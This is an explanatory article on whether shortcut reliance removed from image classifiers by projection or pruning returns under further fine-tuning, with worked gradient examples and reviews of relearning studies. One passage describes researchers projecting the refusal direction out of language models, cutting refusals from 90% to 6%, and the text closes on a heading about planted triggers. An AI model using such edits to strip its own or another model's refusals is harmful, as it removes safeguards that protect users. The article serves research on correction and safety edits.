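# Return of removed shortcut reliance under further fine-tuning

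## What does it mean to remove a shortcut after training?

Shortcut removal means repairing a trained machine-learning model whose predictions depend on a feature with no valid link to its task. Image classifiers pick up such features easily. If most photographs of one class carry an agency's watermark, the watermark predicts the class, and training on those photographs encourages the model to rely on it. An engineer can discard the affected images and retrain from scratch, but that is expensive and wastes good data, so several methods edit the trained model instead. Some project the watermark's direction out of the model's internal representation, while others switch off the units that respond to it. Either edit can immediately reduce the model's reliance on the watermark, but this doesn't guarantee that reliance will stay low if the model is then trained on more watermarked photographs.

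In a small experiment from *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, Delzer and Bender (2026) trained ResNet-18, a standard image network, to tell smiling faces from unsmiling ones in 1,000 portraits from CelebA, a public collection of celebrity photographs. They had added a watermark to the lower right corner of every portrait, bold on 98% of the smiling faces and faint on 98% of the others. The network scored 94.0% on held-out portraits with the same pattern, but 51.3%, about chance, on a test set of 19,400 portraits in which boldness and smiling were unrelated. A correction by projection raised the second score to 65.9%.

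Delzer and Bender did not train the corrected classifier any further. Suppose the owner of such a classifier fine-tunes it a year later on a few thousand new portraits from the same source, with the same watermark. The network may keep its correction, or it may start relying on the watermark again, perhaps sooner than a network that had never used it. Few published experiments test this on an image classifier. Much of the evidence comes from related work on pruned language models, networks with deliberately planted triggers, and machine unlearning, which tries to make a model lose specific knowledge.

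### How a good average hides the watermark

Here, a shortcut is a feature that predicts the label in the training data but has no valid link to the task. The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) uses the term more strictly, calling a correlation in the data spurious and reserving "shortcut" for when a model uses it. An artifact is a specific shortcut feature, such as a watermark, a scanner mark or a background. Data are biased when the artifact and the label are correlated. Whether a link is valid depends on the task. Water behind a bird is an artifact if the task is to classify the bird, but good evidence if the task is to classify the habitat.

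The portraits fall into four groups by class and artifact. The last column of the table gives the accuracy of a hypothetical classifier that uses only the watermark.

| Class | Watermark | Share of the biased data | Accuracy of a pure watermark reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not smiling | faint | 49% | 100% |
| Not smiling | bold | 1% | 0% |
| Smiling | faint | 1% | 0% |
| Smiling | bold | 49% | 100% |

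Such a classifier scores 98% on average without any information about mouths. The real network came close to this. The validation set of 200 portraits held only two from each of the small groups, and the network got all four wrong, which lowered its average accuracy by two percentage points. The failure is clear from worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the combination of class and artifact where the model does worst, which was 0.0% on the validation portraits and 7.3% on the much larger test set.

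Worst-group accuracy measures reliance on a shortcut only indirectly, because a model can also do badly on a group that is small or has hard images. Reliance itself is how much the model's output changes when the artifact is added or removed and all else stays fixed. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) ran this check by hand on an older type of image classifier in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*. About a fifth of the horse photographs in its training collection had a source tag in a corner. Cutting out the tag considerably lowered the classifier's score for "horse", and pasting it onto a picture of a Ferrari changed the prediction from "car" to "horse". They also fine-tuned a neural network on the same collection, and its output barely changed when the tag was removed. Biased data therefore make reliance likely but not certain, so it has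 to be measured in each model.

Anders, Weber and colleagues (2020) turned the check into a formula in *Finding and Removing Clever Hans*. (Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its examiner's body language.) For each artifact-free example x, let g(x) be the same example with the artifact added, and let f be the model. Sensitivity is the average of ‖f(g(x)) − f(x)‖ over the examples. It is zero if adding the artifact never changes the output. If g adds an artifact such as a watermark unrealistically, the formula measures the model's response to something else.

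### Projecting out an artifact's direction

At each layer, a network turns an image into a long list of numbers, called activations, which we can treat as a point in a high-dimensional space. The projection methods assume that adding the artifact to any image moves this point in roughly the same direction.

To estimate the direction, one runs examples with and without the artifact through the network up to a chosen layer and records the activations. Anders and colleagues fit a linear support vector machine to separate the two groups of activations and take the unit vector perpendicular to its boundary as the artifact direction v. A simpler estimate subtracts the mean activation without the artifact from the mean activation with it. Delzer and Bender also tried a "pattern" version, the covariance between activations and the artifact label divided by the label's variance. For a yes-or-no label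 this equals the difference of means, and it usually gave them better corrections than the support vector machine.

Both sets should come from the same class. In biased data the bold watermark and the smile tend to appear together, so comparing portraits with bold and faint watermarks across the whole collection would yield a direction that represents partly the watermark and partly the smile. However, restricting the comparison to one class meant that one of the two sets had only eight training portraits in each class.

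With v in hand, projective class artifact compensation (P-ClArC), the method of Anders and colleagues, inserts one extra step after the chosen layer:

h(x) = (I − vvᵀ)x + vvᵀz

Here x is the vector of activations for one image, I is the identity matrix, and z is the mean activation of the artifact-free examples. The product vᵀx is a single number, the image's position along the artifact direction. Multiplying it by v gives the part of x along that direction, and the first term, (I − vvᵀ)x, subtracts that part from x. The second term sets the image's position along v to the mean for artifact-free examples. Without it, every image would have position zero along v, a value the later layers may never have received in training.

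For example, in two dimensions, let v = (1, 0) and z = (0.2, 0.5). Then h maps both a strongly watermarked image at x = (3, 0.7) and an unwatermarked image at x = (0.1, 0.7) to (0.2, 0.7). In general, vᵀh(x) = vᵀz for every x, because v has length one. The later layers receive the same value along v from every image, so they cannot use it to tell classes apart.

Projecting out v leaves other useful features intact only if they are orthogonal to v. If the watermark and the smile overlap in the representation, the projection also removes some of the information about the smile. It also affects every class, which does harm when an artifact for one class is legitimate evidence for another.

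In the smile experiment the correction was partial, raising worst-group accuracy from 7.3% to 27.6%. Delzer and Bender measured the higher figure after adding the projection and then briefly fine-tuning the model, which means training it further. They insist that only the layers after the projection should change during this step. If the earlier layers change too, the network may come to represent the watermark along a direction other than the fixed v, and the projection would no longer remove it. Anders and colleagues wrote from the start that P-ClArC suppresses artifacts but does not truly unlearn them, because the weights cannot adapt.

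### Pruning units, for good or only once

Unit pruning is a less precise method that finds the units whose activations respond to the artifact and sets their activations or weights to zero. In the notation above, zeroing a single unit is a projection in which v points along that unit's axis and the replacement value is zero. The watermark's direction may run across hundreds of units, each of which also carries other information, so pruning works best when a few units carry most of the artifact's signal and little else. Pruning often lowers accuracy, and fine-tuning is a common way to restore it, so a pruned model may be trained further within hours of its correction. *An Information Asymmetry Game for Trigger-based DNN Model Watermarking* (2025) describes this combination of pruning and fine-tuning for a related purpose, removing ownership marks embedded in a model.

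The effect of further training depends on how the unit was pruned. A permanent mask multiplies the unit's activation by zero at every pass, during later training as well as in use, so the unit contributes nothing however the weights around it change. If the engineer instead sets weights to zero once and training continues as usual, those weights can change again. If only the unit's outgoing weights were cleared, the unit still responds to the watermark, and the next update can reconnect it.

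Projection can also be either a separate step or a change to the weights. For a linear classifier with weights w and offset b, Anders and colleagues show that the projection step can be absorbed into the parameters by changing the weights to (I − vvᵀ)w and the offset to b + wᵀvvᵀz. The two versions give identical outputs at first but may behave differently after one round of training, because the separate step keeps blocking v however w changes, whereas the absorbed weights can grow back along v. Even a mask or a fixed projection doesn't guarantee that the shortcut stays removed, since the model can learn to detect the artifact through features that aren't blocked.

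### Output, representation and relearning

A correction may change how much the model's output relies on the artifact, how much information about the artifact its representation contains, and how easily it relearns the shortcut. In practice, a correction can change one of these without changing the others.

It is well documented that a network's output can fail to reflect what the network represents internally, though most of the evidence concerns the valid feature. In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) trained a network on Waterbirds, a set of composite images in which land birds mostly appear on land and water birds mostly on water. Only 240 of the 4,795 training images break this pattern. The network's worst-group accuracy was 73.8%, but it rose to 93.7% when the same kinds of bird were shown on plain grey,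 nearly matching the 94.7% of a network trained on balanced backgrounds. The original network had learned to recognise the birds, but its output gave the background too much weight. On a harder set of artificial images, some networks scored 0% on the worst group, yet a simple classifier fitted to their internal features could still recover the valid feature with high accuracy.

Their remedy is therefore to retrain only the last layer, on a small set of images in which background and bird are unrelated. This reduces reliance on the background, but the features that encode it remain because retraining doesn't change the earlier layers. P-ClArC goes further by using a projection to block one direction at one layer, but the layers before the projection still compute the watermark exactly as they did before.

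Ease of relearning is a third property, and neither testing outputs nor searching the representation for information is enough to determine it. A network might detect the watermark perfectly but give the detector a weight of zero in its last layer, so that it doesn't rely on the watermark at all. Training can restore the shortcut by changing that one weight, while a network that never learned the watermark has to build the detector first. A residue is structure like this that remains in the weights after a removal and makes the shortcut easier to relearn. Suppression is a correction that lowers reliance but leaves a residue. After durable removal, the model would learn the shortcut no faster than a comparable model that never had it. The subject here is ease of relearning, and the other two properties are partial clues to it.

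### Why training continues, and why the bias comes with it

The distinction matters mainly because corrected models are commonly trained further. A hospital may want to adapt a diagnostic classifier to its own scanners. A company may reuse an image network for a new task, as Kirichenko and colleagues did when they started from a network trained on ImageNet, a very large general collection of photographs. Developers may also update a model periodically on recent data, and some correction methods themselves include fine-tuning.

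The new data often carry the old bias because whatever produced it is still present. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* distinguishes correlations that exist in the world from those introduced by sampling. Water birds do spend more time on water, so even a representative new set of photographs will show that link. A better sample could in principle remove sampling bias, but an update usually draws on the same source. Delzer and Bender describe a plausible medical example in which one hospital does mainly preventive screening, another specialises in breast cancer, and their laboratories produce tissue images with different colour casts. Colour then predicts cancer, and next year's images from the same two hospitals will repeat the pattern. Stock photographs can repeat a bias in the same way. *Sparse Visual Counterfactual Explanations in Image Space* (2022) reports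 watermarks on 90 of the 1,300 ImageNet training pictures of Granny Smith apples, 53 of them from the stock agency iStockphoto. Collecting more apple pictures from that agency's previews would add more watermarked images.

More training on such data does not remove an artifact by itself. Anders and colleagues fine-tuned an uncorrected ImageNet network for ten epochs (full passes through the data) on unmodified images from 100 classes. In their example from the class "carton", the network's prediction came to depend more on a watermark of Chinese characters and less on the cartons. Because this is a single image and the network had never been corrected, the example does not show whether a removed shortcut returns. Fine-tuning can also introduce a new artifact. The neural network that barely reacted to the horse tag recognised aeroplanes partly by the padding at the edges of the picture, which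 Lapuschkin and colleagues traced to the final fine-tuning phase.

Validation accuracy, the usual quality check, is poorly suited to detecting any of this. If the validation images come from the same source as the new training images, a network scores higher when it returns to using the watermark. On portraits with the proportions in the table, a classifier that has returned entirely to the watermark is right 98% of the time, so it outscores one that classifies by the smile itself and is right 90% of the time. An engineer who keeps the version with the higher validation accuracy will therefore keep the one that relies on the watermark again.

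## How can training restore a shortcut that was blocked?

A correction changes the model but not the data. If the watermark still predicts the label, relying on it still lowers the training loss, so gradient descent will move any adjustable weight that can restore that reliance. How fast the reliance returns, and through which weights, depends on the correction. A network with one layer before the projection and one after it is small enough to analyze by hand.

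### One gradient step behind a projection

Let the network's output be

ŷ = uᵀPWx

Here x is the input, W is the weight matrix of the first layer, P is the projection and u holds the weights of the last layer. (P-ClArC also adds the same constant to every image, which doesn't affect reliance.) One coordinate of x is the artifact a, which is +1 for a bold watermark and −1 for a faint one. If eₐ is the unit vector along that coordinate, the watermark moves the representation in the direction Weₐ. The projection removes this direction as it was at the time of the correction, when W was W₀, so PW₀eₐ = 0.

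Increasing a by one with everything else fixed changes the output by uᵀPWeₐ, so this quantity is the network's reliance on the watermark. It starts at zero for any u.

Now train the network with the loss ½(y − ŷ)², keeping P fixed. For a single example the gradient with respect to W is −(y − ŷ)Puxᵀ. One step with learning rate η, averaged over the training data, gives

W₁ = W₀ + η E[(y − ŷ)Puxᵀ]

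To get the new reliance, multiply by uᵀP on the left and by eₐ on the right. The first term vanishes because PW₀eₐ = 0. In the second, xᵀeₐ is just a, and uᵀPPu equals ‖Pu‖² because P = I − vvᵀ is symmetric, which makes uᵀP the transpose of Pu. This leaves

uᵀPW₁eₐ = η‖Pu‖² · E[(y − ŷ)a]

Any change to u in the same step adds only a term in η². The projection still removes the same direction as before, but W now maps part of the watermark signal along Pu, which P does not remove.

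Suppose the label and the artifact are both ±1 and agree in 95% of cases, so E[ya] = 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.9. Suppose the corrected network always predicts the correct sign but too small a magnitude, with ŷ = 0.6y. The remaining error is 0.4y, so E[(y − ŷ)a] = 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36. With η = 0.1 and ‖Pu‖² = 1, the first step raises reliance from zero to 0.036.

How reliance changes in later steps depends on how well the valid evidence predicts the label. In the simplest case, the 0.6 comes from one valid feature that always equals the label, and only W changes. Reliance then reaches 0.065 after two steps and peaks at about 0.16 after 15. It then falls slowly as the valid feature gradually accounts for every label, and is still 0.07 after 100 steps. A short fine-tuning run could easily stop near the peak. If the valid feature matches the label only 90% of the time, and the mismatches are unrelated to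 the watermark, reliance settles at about 0.67 without falling back. That is twice the weight on the valid feature, because the watermark is now the better predictor.

### Which data push reliance up

The correlation between the artifact and the network's remaining error, E[(y − ŷ)a], drives the return. In *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026) find the same dependence for a linear model in which a penalty rather than a projection discourages use of the artifact's direction. In *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026) report a similar result for language models with fixed features, where the size of the first fine-tuning step is the difference between the next-word probabilities in the new data and in the old.

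On balanced data, the watermark is unrelated to the label and to the valid features, so the correlation is zero and reliance on the watermark stays at zero. Reliance also stays at zero if the valid features already fit every label exactly, because there is no error left for the watermark to reduce.

Most classifiers never reach an exact fit, because they train with cross-entropy, a loss that shrinks as the model grows more confident in the right answer but never reaches zero. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, prove a related result for linear classifiers that maximise their margin, the distance between the decision boundary and the nearest examples. Under a spurious correlation, such a classifier can put weight on the unwanted feature even when the valid features alone would give 100% accuracy, because using both widens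 the margin.

If none of the fine-tuning data contain the watermark, a is always zero and the gradient pushes reliance neither up nor down. A lemma in *LEVI* (Roh, Liu and colleagues, 2024), which builds on earlier work, states that if a pretrained model has a non-zero weight on a shortcut feature, fine-tuning on data that lack the feature leaves that weight in place. Clean portraits would therefore not restore reliance on the watermark, but they would not remove any reliance that the correction left behind either. Balanced portraits would do more, because the watermark is present but uninformative, so any reliance on it causes errors that training then reduces. *LEVI* excludes the case considered here, in which both rounds of training share the same shortcut.

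### Freezing the layers before the projection

In the linear network, keeping W fixed at W₀ completely prevents training from restoring reliance. PW₀eₐ then remains zero, so uᵀPW₀eₐ is also zero for every possible u, however training changes the last layer.

For this reason, Delzer and Bender warn that only the layers after the projection should change during fine-tuning. Otherwise, the artifact could move off the blocked direction. They add that fine-tuning is unnecessary when the artifact occurs in only one class, the setting for which Anders and colleagues designed the method. In that setting, the flawed and ideal decision boundaries already classify all projected images the same way. With other distributions of the artifact, some fine-tuning may be needed, and then it matters which layers are frozen.

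Fel and colleagues observed this kind of movement in a real image network. They trained DINOv2, a vision model pretrained without labels, on their own version of the Waterbirds task, in which bird and background agreed in all 2,066 training images. They penalized the output for depending on the background's direction. When the penalty stayed on the original direction, the network came to represent the background along a different one. Without a penalty, the direction barely moved. Recomputing the direction every 50 steps kept the penalty on the background's current direction, and worst-group accuracy rose from about 85% to 95%. Because the penalty was active while the network learned the task, the experiment doesn't measure whether reliance returns after a correction is finished, but it shows that an image network with trainable early layers can move an artifact off a blocked direction during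 ordinary training.

Freezing is less reliable outside the linear example, for two reasons. First, the estimated direction is never exact. If it lies 10 degrees away from the true one, the projection leaves a fraction sin 10° ≈ 0.17 of the artifact's signal, which the frozen early layers pass on to later layers. A weight about six times larger restores the signal to full strength but also amplifies any noise in the same direction. Training can therefore still restore reliance, but more slowly than if the signal were unblocked. The gradient on u is proportional to the signal that gets through, and so is the effect of any change in u on reliance. The first step therefore restores only about 0.17² ≈ 3% as much reliance as it would without the projection.

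Errors of this kind are likely when the data is biased. Kumar and colleagues show that a linear classifier trained to detect a concept may also use the task's valid features, even when the concept's own features would be enough for perfect accuracy. Its direction then slants towards the task. In their illustration, a profession classifier does not use gender at first, but projecting out the slanted gender direction makes its output depend on gender. Their experiments are mostly on text, but the choice of estimator also matters for images. With DINOv2 frozen, Fel and colleagues got worst-group accuracy of roughly 90% by penalising the difference of means, and roughly 80% by penalising the direction of a logistic classifier fitted to the same balanced images.

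The other reason is that a linear projection can leave information that only a nonlinear layer can use, and later layers are usually nonlinear. Suppose that on some other axis of the representation, every portrait with a faint watermark sits at 0, while half of those with a bold one sit at +1 and half at −1. The two groups have the same mean, so any linear readout of this axis has the same average for both. But if t is a portrait's position on the axis, two units that compute max(0, t) and max(0, −t) can separate the groups, because their sum is 0 for every faint watermark and 1 for every bold one.

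Even the best linear erasure can leave a concept recoverable. LEACE (least-squares concept erasure) adjusts a representation so that no linear predictor of the concept can do better than a constant guess. According to *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026), it removes at most one direction for a yes-or-no concept, and a nonlinear network may still recover the concept. *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) gives an example in which a curved boundary still separates the two groups. *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (2026) adds that a later model may infer the concept indirectly from information that the erasure preserved, especially when task and concept are correlated, as they are in biased data.

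Fel and colleagues applied LEACE at the ninth layer of a trainable DINOv2 and found that nonlinear information about the background remained. They measured how well detectors could tell land from water backgrounds, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. At that layer, the original direction scored 0.44, a newly fitted linear detector scored 0.59, and a nonlinear detector scored above 0.98. Within two more layers, both linear detectors worked again. LEACE had made the mean positions of the two backgrounds equal, but their distributions still had different shapes, and the following layers turned that difference back into a simple direction.

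*Slowing Learning by Erasing Simple Features* (Quirke and Belrose, 2025) suggests that erasing linear information hinders learning without preventing it. Quirke and Belrose used LEACE to erase all linear information about the class from the pixels of three image collections, then trained new networks on the result. The networks still learned, but consistently more slowly in every architecture tested, and making them wider hardly helped. When the spread of the classes was also equalised, some modern networks learned poorly for about 16 epochs and then reached a lower loss than on unedited images, because the edit differed by class and left traces of it in the images. All these networks learned the whole class label from scratch, so the speeds don't carry over to a corrected classifier.

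### Which pruned units can recover

Whether training restores a pruned shortcut depends on which weights the engineer set to zero. A unit with incoming weights w, bias b and activation function φ has activation h = φ(wᵀx + b) and adds c·h to the output, where c is its outgoing weight. A gradient step changes c by ηE[(y − ŷ)h] and w by ηE[(y − ŷ)cφ′(wᵀx + b)x]. The step for b is the same as for w without the final x. The outgoing weight therefore changes only if the unit is active, and the incoming weights change only if the outgoing weight is non-zero.

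| Set to zero once | Next gradient step | What can follow |
|---|---|---|
| Outgoing weight only | The outgoing weight changes at once | The intact detector reconnects |
| Incoming weights, bias and outgoing weight | No change if φ(0) = 0 | The unit stays dead |
| Incoming weights and bias | Incoming weights change with tanh or GELU, but not with ReLU | The unit may learn a new detector |
| Incoming weights, with the bias kept | With ReLU, incoming weights change only if the bias is positive | The unit may learn a new detector |

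ReLU outputs max(0, t). Its slope at exactly zero is undefined, and the usual software sets it to zero, so a ReLU unit whose incoming weights and bias are all zero receives no gradient. The slope of tanh at zero is 1 and that of GELU is 0.5, which is enough to restart learning. The second row also has exceptions. A sigmoid unit outputs 0.5 when its input is zero, so its outgoing weight can start to change. An optimiser that keeps its momentum from before the pruning can also move a zeroed weight without any new gradient.

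Training can restore a shortcut much faster if the unit that detects it survives. Suppose pruning set only the unit's outgoing weight to zero, so the unit still responds to the watermark with strength h. The reliance restored by the first training step is proportional to h², because a stronger response makes the outgoing weight grow faster and also increases the effect of that weight. With the numbers used above, the first step restores 0.036 of reliance if h = a, 0.324 if h = 3a, and less than 0.001 if h = 0.1a.

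Permanently disabling one unit, either by zeroing all its weights and its bias or by masking it, doesn't stop other units from learning the shortcut. The error still correlates with the watermark, and this correlation affects the gradients of every active unit with a non-zero outgoing weight. Units that responded weakly to the watermark before pruning can come to respond more strongly, and units that didn't respond to it can start to.

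### Reconnecting, rerouting and learning afresh

These examples suggest three ways a shortcut can return. In reconnecting, the network still has its old detector for the artifact, and training restores the detector's influence on the output. In rerouting, earlier parts of the network still detect the artifact, but the signal reaches the output through directions or units that the correction didn't change. In learning afresh, the network builds a new detector from the input. Reconnecting and rerouting reuse what the correction left in place, so they should be faster than learning the shortcut in a control model, which is a comparable model that never had it. Learning afresh should take about as long as learning the shortcut in the control model.

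The linear network shows that the routes can be hard to tell apart. The formula for its first step does not depend on how strongly W₀ once responded to the watermark, so the old weights in that layer do not speed up the shortcut's return. If x stands for raw pixels, the network is in effect learning the shortcut from scratch. In a deep network, however, x is the output of earlier layers. If those layers already respond to the watermark with strength k, the first step is k² times as large, and the same formula describes rerouting.

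*Mechanistically Analyzing the Effects of Fine-Tuning on Procedurally Defined Tasks* (Jain, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) gave influential early evidence that detectors survive. The researchers took small transformers, the type of network used in language models, that had learned to count the letter a in a string, and fine-tuned them to count b. In some runs every string contained exactly one more b than a, so the networks could use the shortcut of counting a and adding one. Networks with little earlier practice at counting b used this shortcut and performed well only as long as the pattern held.

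After this fine-tuning, the networks counted a poorly. But when the learning rate had been small, removing 5 to 15 neurons restored the skill, and a linear detector could still read the number of a's from the intermediate layers. Jain and colleagues concluded that fine-tuning had mostly added a thin "wrapper" over abilities that remained intact. When they trained the networks to count a again, those that had taken the shortcut needed about 3,000 iterations. A network that had previously learned only to count b needed 4,500, and succeeded only with the larger of the two learning rates. Networks with more prior practice at counting b recovered in 100 to 1,000 iterations.

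In a more realistic test, Jain and colleagues took models that write simple children's stories, fine-tuned them to stop writing plot twists, and then trained them to write twists again. They also trained a control model, whose original training data contained no twists, to write them. Before retraining, most of the fine-tuned models still wrote more twists than the control, which makes their quick recovery hard to interpret. Combining data filtering with randomisation lowered the rate to the control's 12%, making that comparison fairer. The table gives the share of stories with a twist during retraining.

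| Model | Start | 30 iterations | 300 iterations | 3,000 iterations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twists removed, larger learning rate | 12% | 56% | 69% | 75% |
| Twists removed, smaller learning rate | 12% | 44% | 81% | 81% |
| Control | 12% | 31% | 44% | 81% |

The corrected models were ahead early on, but the control caught up by the end. Nearly all the percentages Jain and colleagues report are multiples of one sixteenth, which suggests that each was calculated from few stories, so the exact gaps deserve little weight. Jain and colleagues also removed the shortcut by fine-tuning. Projection and pruning intervene more directly and may leave more or less of the shortcut behind.

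Later work on language models broadly supports the idea that fine-tuning adds a thin layer over abilities that survive underneath. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), a review, concludes from several studies that current fine-tuning methods make mainly shallow edits to existing representations. In *Fine Until Fine-Tuned Further* (2026), a model trained on repeated solutions lost much of its reasoning accuracy after a later round of instruction tuning. A single update on how to reason raised its accuracy from 59.3% to 84.7%, and five updates closed almost the whole gap to a model trained on each solution once.

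However, the speed of relearning can be misleading on its own. *Probe-Geometry Alignment* (2026) reports that a memorised secret came back after one to three steps of direct training in models edited to suppress it, while the unedited model took two. A detector could read the secret from the edited model throughout, so the information had survived. But a model that had never seen the secret might also memorise it within a few steps. The step counts cover only edited and unedited models, so they don't show how much of the speed came from the surviving information.

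Luo and colleagues confirmed more carefully that internal features survive fine-tuning, but found that they don't last indefinitely. They trained transformers on an artificial grammar and then fine-tuned them on text that used only half of its rules. The networks soon stopped using the omitted rules in their output, but continued to interpret them correctly in context for orders of magnitude more steps. The internal representation eventually decayed as small random changes in the weights accumulated. Halving the learning rate doubles the time until the behaviour disappears but quadruples the time until the representation does, so fine-tuning at a low learning rate is especially likely to leave old features intact. A model trained on two languages and then fine-tuned on one showed a similar pattern. The old features in all these runs had become useless or nearly so, whereas a watermark in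 biased data is still useful, so there is even less reason to expect its detector to fade.

The closest evidence for rerouting comes from Glass, Tucker and colleagues (2026) in *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* They estimated the direction associated with refusing harmful requests in five language models and projected it out of the weights, completely in three models and to varying degrees in the other two. The average refusal rate fell from 90% to 6%. After they fine-tuned the models for 1,024 steps on ordinary instruction data, of which only about 0.1% were refusals, the rate rose to 61%. Unedited models stayed close to their original rate under the same training.

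Training did not simply reverse the projection, although it could have, since the projection was part of the weights. The weights regained only about 1% of the strength they had lost along the refusal direction. Training changed them almost three times as much along that direction as along a random one, but the change was nearly at right angles to the pattern that the edit had removed. In a second experiment, reinforcement learning gave the models a much weaker signal in favour of refusing, and the refusal rate stayed at 7%. This result fits the linear example, in which the pressure to return comes from what the new data reward, although the two experiments also differed in data and settings.

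Glass and colleagues did not identify the mechanism that restored refusal. They suspect that the restored refusal no longer depends on the old direction, but they did not project that direction out again to check. They also did not fine-tune a model that had never learned to refuse, so they can't tell how much of the recovery relied on old circuits and how much was new learning.

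## How much returns when pruned networks are retrained?

A pruned network can regain nearly all of its original score after a short round of retraining. This is evidence that pruning left something behind only if a control model takes longer to reach the same score. Many pruning experiments lack such a control, so their recovery figures can look more alarming than they are.

### A language model that lost half its neurons

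In *Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts*, Lo, Cohen and Barez (2024) ran the experiment that most directly follows a pruned concept through retraining. They first fine-tuned three transformers (DistilBERT, DistilGPT2 and GPT-2) for three epochs each on named entity recognition, the task of finding the names of people, places, organisations and other entities in a text. They scored the models by F1, which ranges from 0 to 1 and combines precision (the share of marked names that are correct) with recall (the share of real names that the model finds).

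Next, to find the neurons that respond to place names, they ran sentences with labelled place names through the model and recorded every neuron's activations. A neuron's score was the absolute difference between its mean activation on place names and on other words. For example, a neuron that averages 0.9 on place names and 0.2 on other words scores 0.7. One that averages 0.1 and 0.6 scores 0.5, so a neuron that is less active on place names can also rank high. The score does not measure how much the model's output depends on the neuron.

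Lo and colleagues then zeroed the weights of the top half of all the model's neurons and retrained the model on the same task. As a baseline, they pruned a random half of DistilGPT2. The table gives F1 for all types of name together, averaged over three runs.

| Stage | DistilBERT, place-name neurons pruned | DistilGPT2, place-name neurons pruned | DistilGPT2, random neurons pruned |
|---|---|---|---|
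| Before pruning | 0.937 | 0.434 | 0.443 |
| After pruning | 0.034 | 0.385 | 0.219 |
| 2 epochs of retraining | 0.915 | 0.454 | 0.330 |
| 4 epochs | 0.924 | 0.472 | 0.402 |
| 8 epochs | 0.928 | 0.507 | 0.453 |

DistilBERT lost almost all of its performance when pruned and regained nearly all of it after two epochs of retraining. Its F1 on place names alone fell from 0.959 to 0.049, then recovered to 0.941. Pruning the neurons that respond to people's names reduced overall F1 from 0.938 to 0.037, and retraining raised it to 0.905.

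### Which neurons took over

Lo and colleagues also tracked where in the network the concept reappeared. They gave each neuron a saliency between 0 and 1 based on its rank, then measured how the neurons above 0.5 were distributed across layers. In DistilBERT, the largest share moved from layer 6, the last layer, to layer 4. Layer 6's share fell from 22.1% before pruning to 9.0% after pruning and retraining, while layer 4's rose from 13.5% to 20.1%.

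Some of this shift may come from the pruning itself. Lo and colleagues pruned the top half of the saliency ranking, the neurons with a saliency above 0.5, so layer 6 lost more neurons than any other layer. They adjusted the shares for the number of neurons left in each layer. But when they averaged saliency over the neurons of each layer, layers 5 and 6 still had the highest averages after retraining. It seems safer to conclude that the concept spread towards the middle of the network than that it moved there.

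The figures for the other two models are less clear. In GPT-2 the salient neurons ended up spread fairly evenly across the layers. In DistilGPT2 the last layer's share fell from 25.8% to 7.8%, but in the random-pruning experiment its share before any pruning was only 7.0%. Both experiments started from a DistilGPT2 fine-tuned in the same way, so either the measure varies a lot between runs or one of the tables contains an error.

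Lo and colleagues examined what the new place-name neurons had done before by comparing the five words that activated each neuron most strongly before pruning and after retraining. One neuron in layer 5 of DistilBERT had responded most to "1970", "Bronze", "Administrative", "Thoroughbred" and "Egyptian". After two epochs of retraining, its top words were "Palestinian", "Maltese", "Egyptian", "Venezuelan" and "Damascus". The DistilBERT neurons that came to respond to place names tended to be ones that had already responded to related words. This would be rerouting, in which the signal returns through neurons that pruning had spared.

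Lo and colleagues warn against drawing a definite link, and some of their other results support the warning. In DistilGPT2, most neurons' content remained similar to what it had been before, whether or not they had come to represent place names. After DistilBERT's neurons for people's names were removed and the model was retrained, layer 6 had the highest average saliency, 0.872, but its average similarity to its earlier content was only 0.043 on a scale from −1 to 1.

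Retraining also changes neurons in an unpruned network. *Sparse but Not Simpler* (2026) reports that, in 10 of 14 comparisons, fine-tuning alone changed measures of a vision transformer's internal features at least as much as pruning to 70% sparsity did. Lo and colleagues did not retrain an unpruned model, so they cannot separate the effect of pruning on the layers from that of up to eight more epochs of training.

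Some independent evidence suggests that surviving neurons, rather than revived ones, account for most of the change after a network becomes sparse. *Fundamental Limits of Neural Network Sparsification* (2026) followed networks trained on two collections of simple artificial images for 100 epochs after they had reached their final sparsity. The share of dead neurons hardly changed, going from 34.4% to 34.7% on the first collection and from 62.7% to 59.8% on the second. The number of specialised neurons changed much more, falling by 54% on the first and rising by 82% on the second, so survivors don't always become more specialised. The sparsification did not target a particular concept on either collection.

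### Why the recovery doesn't show residue

The task in the experiment by Lo and colleagues was named entity recognition, which includes finding places. The model therefore had to relearn place names to score well. A smile classifier, by contrast, can rely on the mouth and may need a watermark only for images it would otherwise misclassify.

The pruning was also far from selective. Lo and colleagues describe the damage to place names as even more pronounced than the damage to names in general, but F1 fell by about 95% for places and 96% overall. Losing half its neurons badly damaged the whole model, so its recovery shows that a network in that state can relearn its task. This is little evidence about whether a precise removal would last.

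Two epochs is also a substantial amount of training, about 3,750 updates at eight sentences per update on the 14,987-sentence English training set. The original DistilBERT, which had never done this task, needed only three epochs to reach 0.937. The figures don't show that the pruned model relearned the task faster than the original learned it. A fair control would be a DistilBERT with the same neurons pruned before it had any training on names.

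In DistilGPT2, pruning the place-name neurons lowered F1 by only 0.049, while pruning random neurons lowered it by 0.224. The ranking had evidently selected neurons that the model could mostly do without. After two epochs of retraining, the model pruned for place names already had a higher F1 than before pruning, and after eight it was 0.073 higher. The original model's three epochs of training had clearly not been enough, so part of the "recovery" is ordinary learning that was unfinished before pruning.

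The randomly pruned model gained 0.111 in its first two epochs of retraining, while the model with its concept neurons pruned gained 0.069. The randomly pruned model took longer to return to its starting score because pruning had lowered its score more. Lo and colleagues instead interpret its slower recovery as a sign that fast relearning is specific to concept neurons.

### A trigger in place of the artifact

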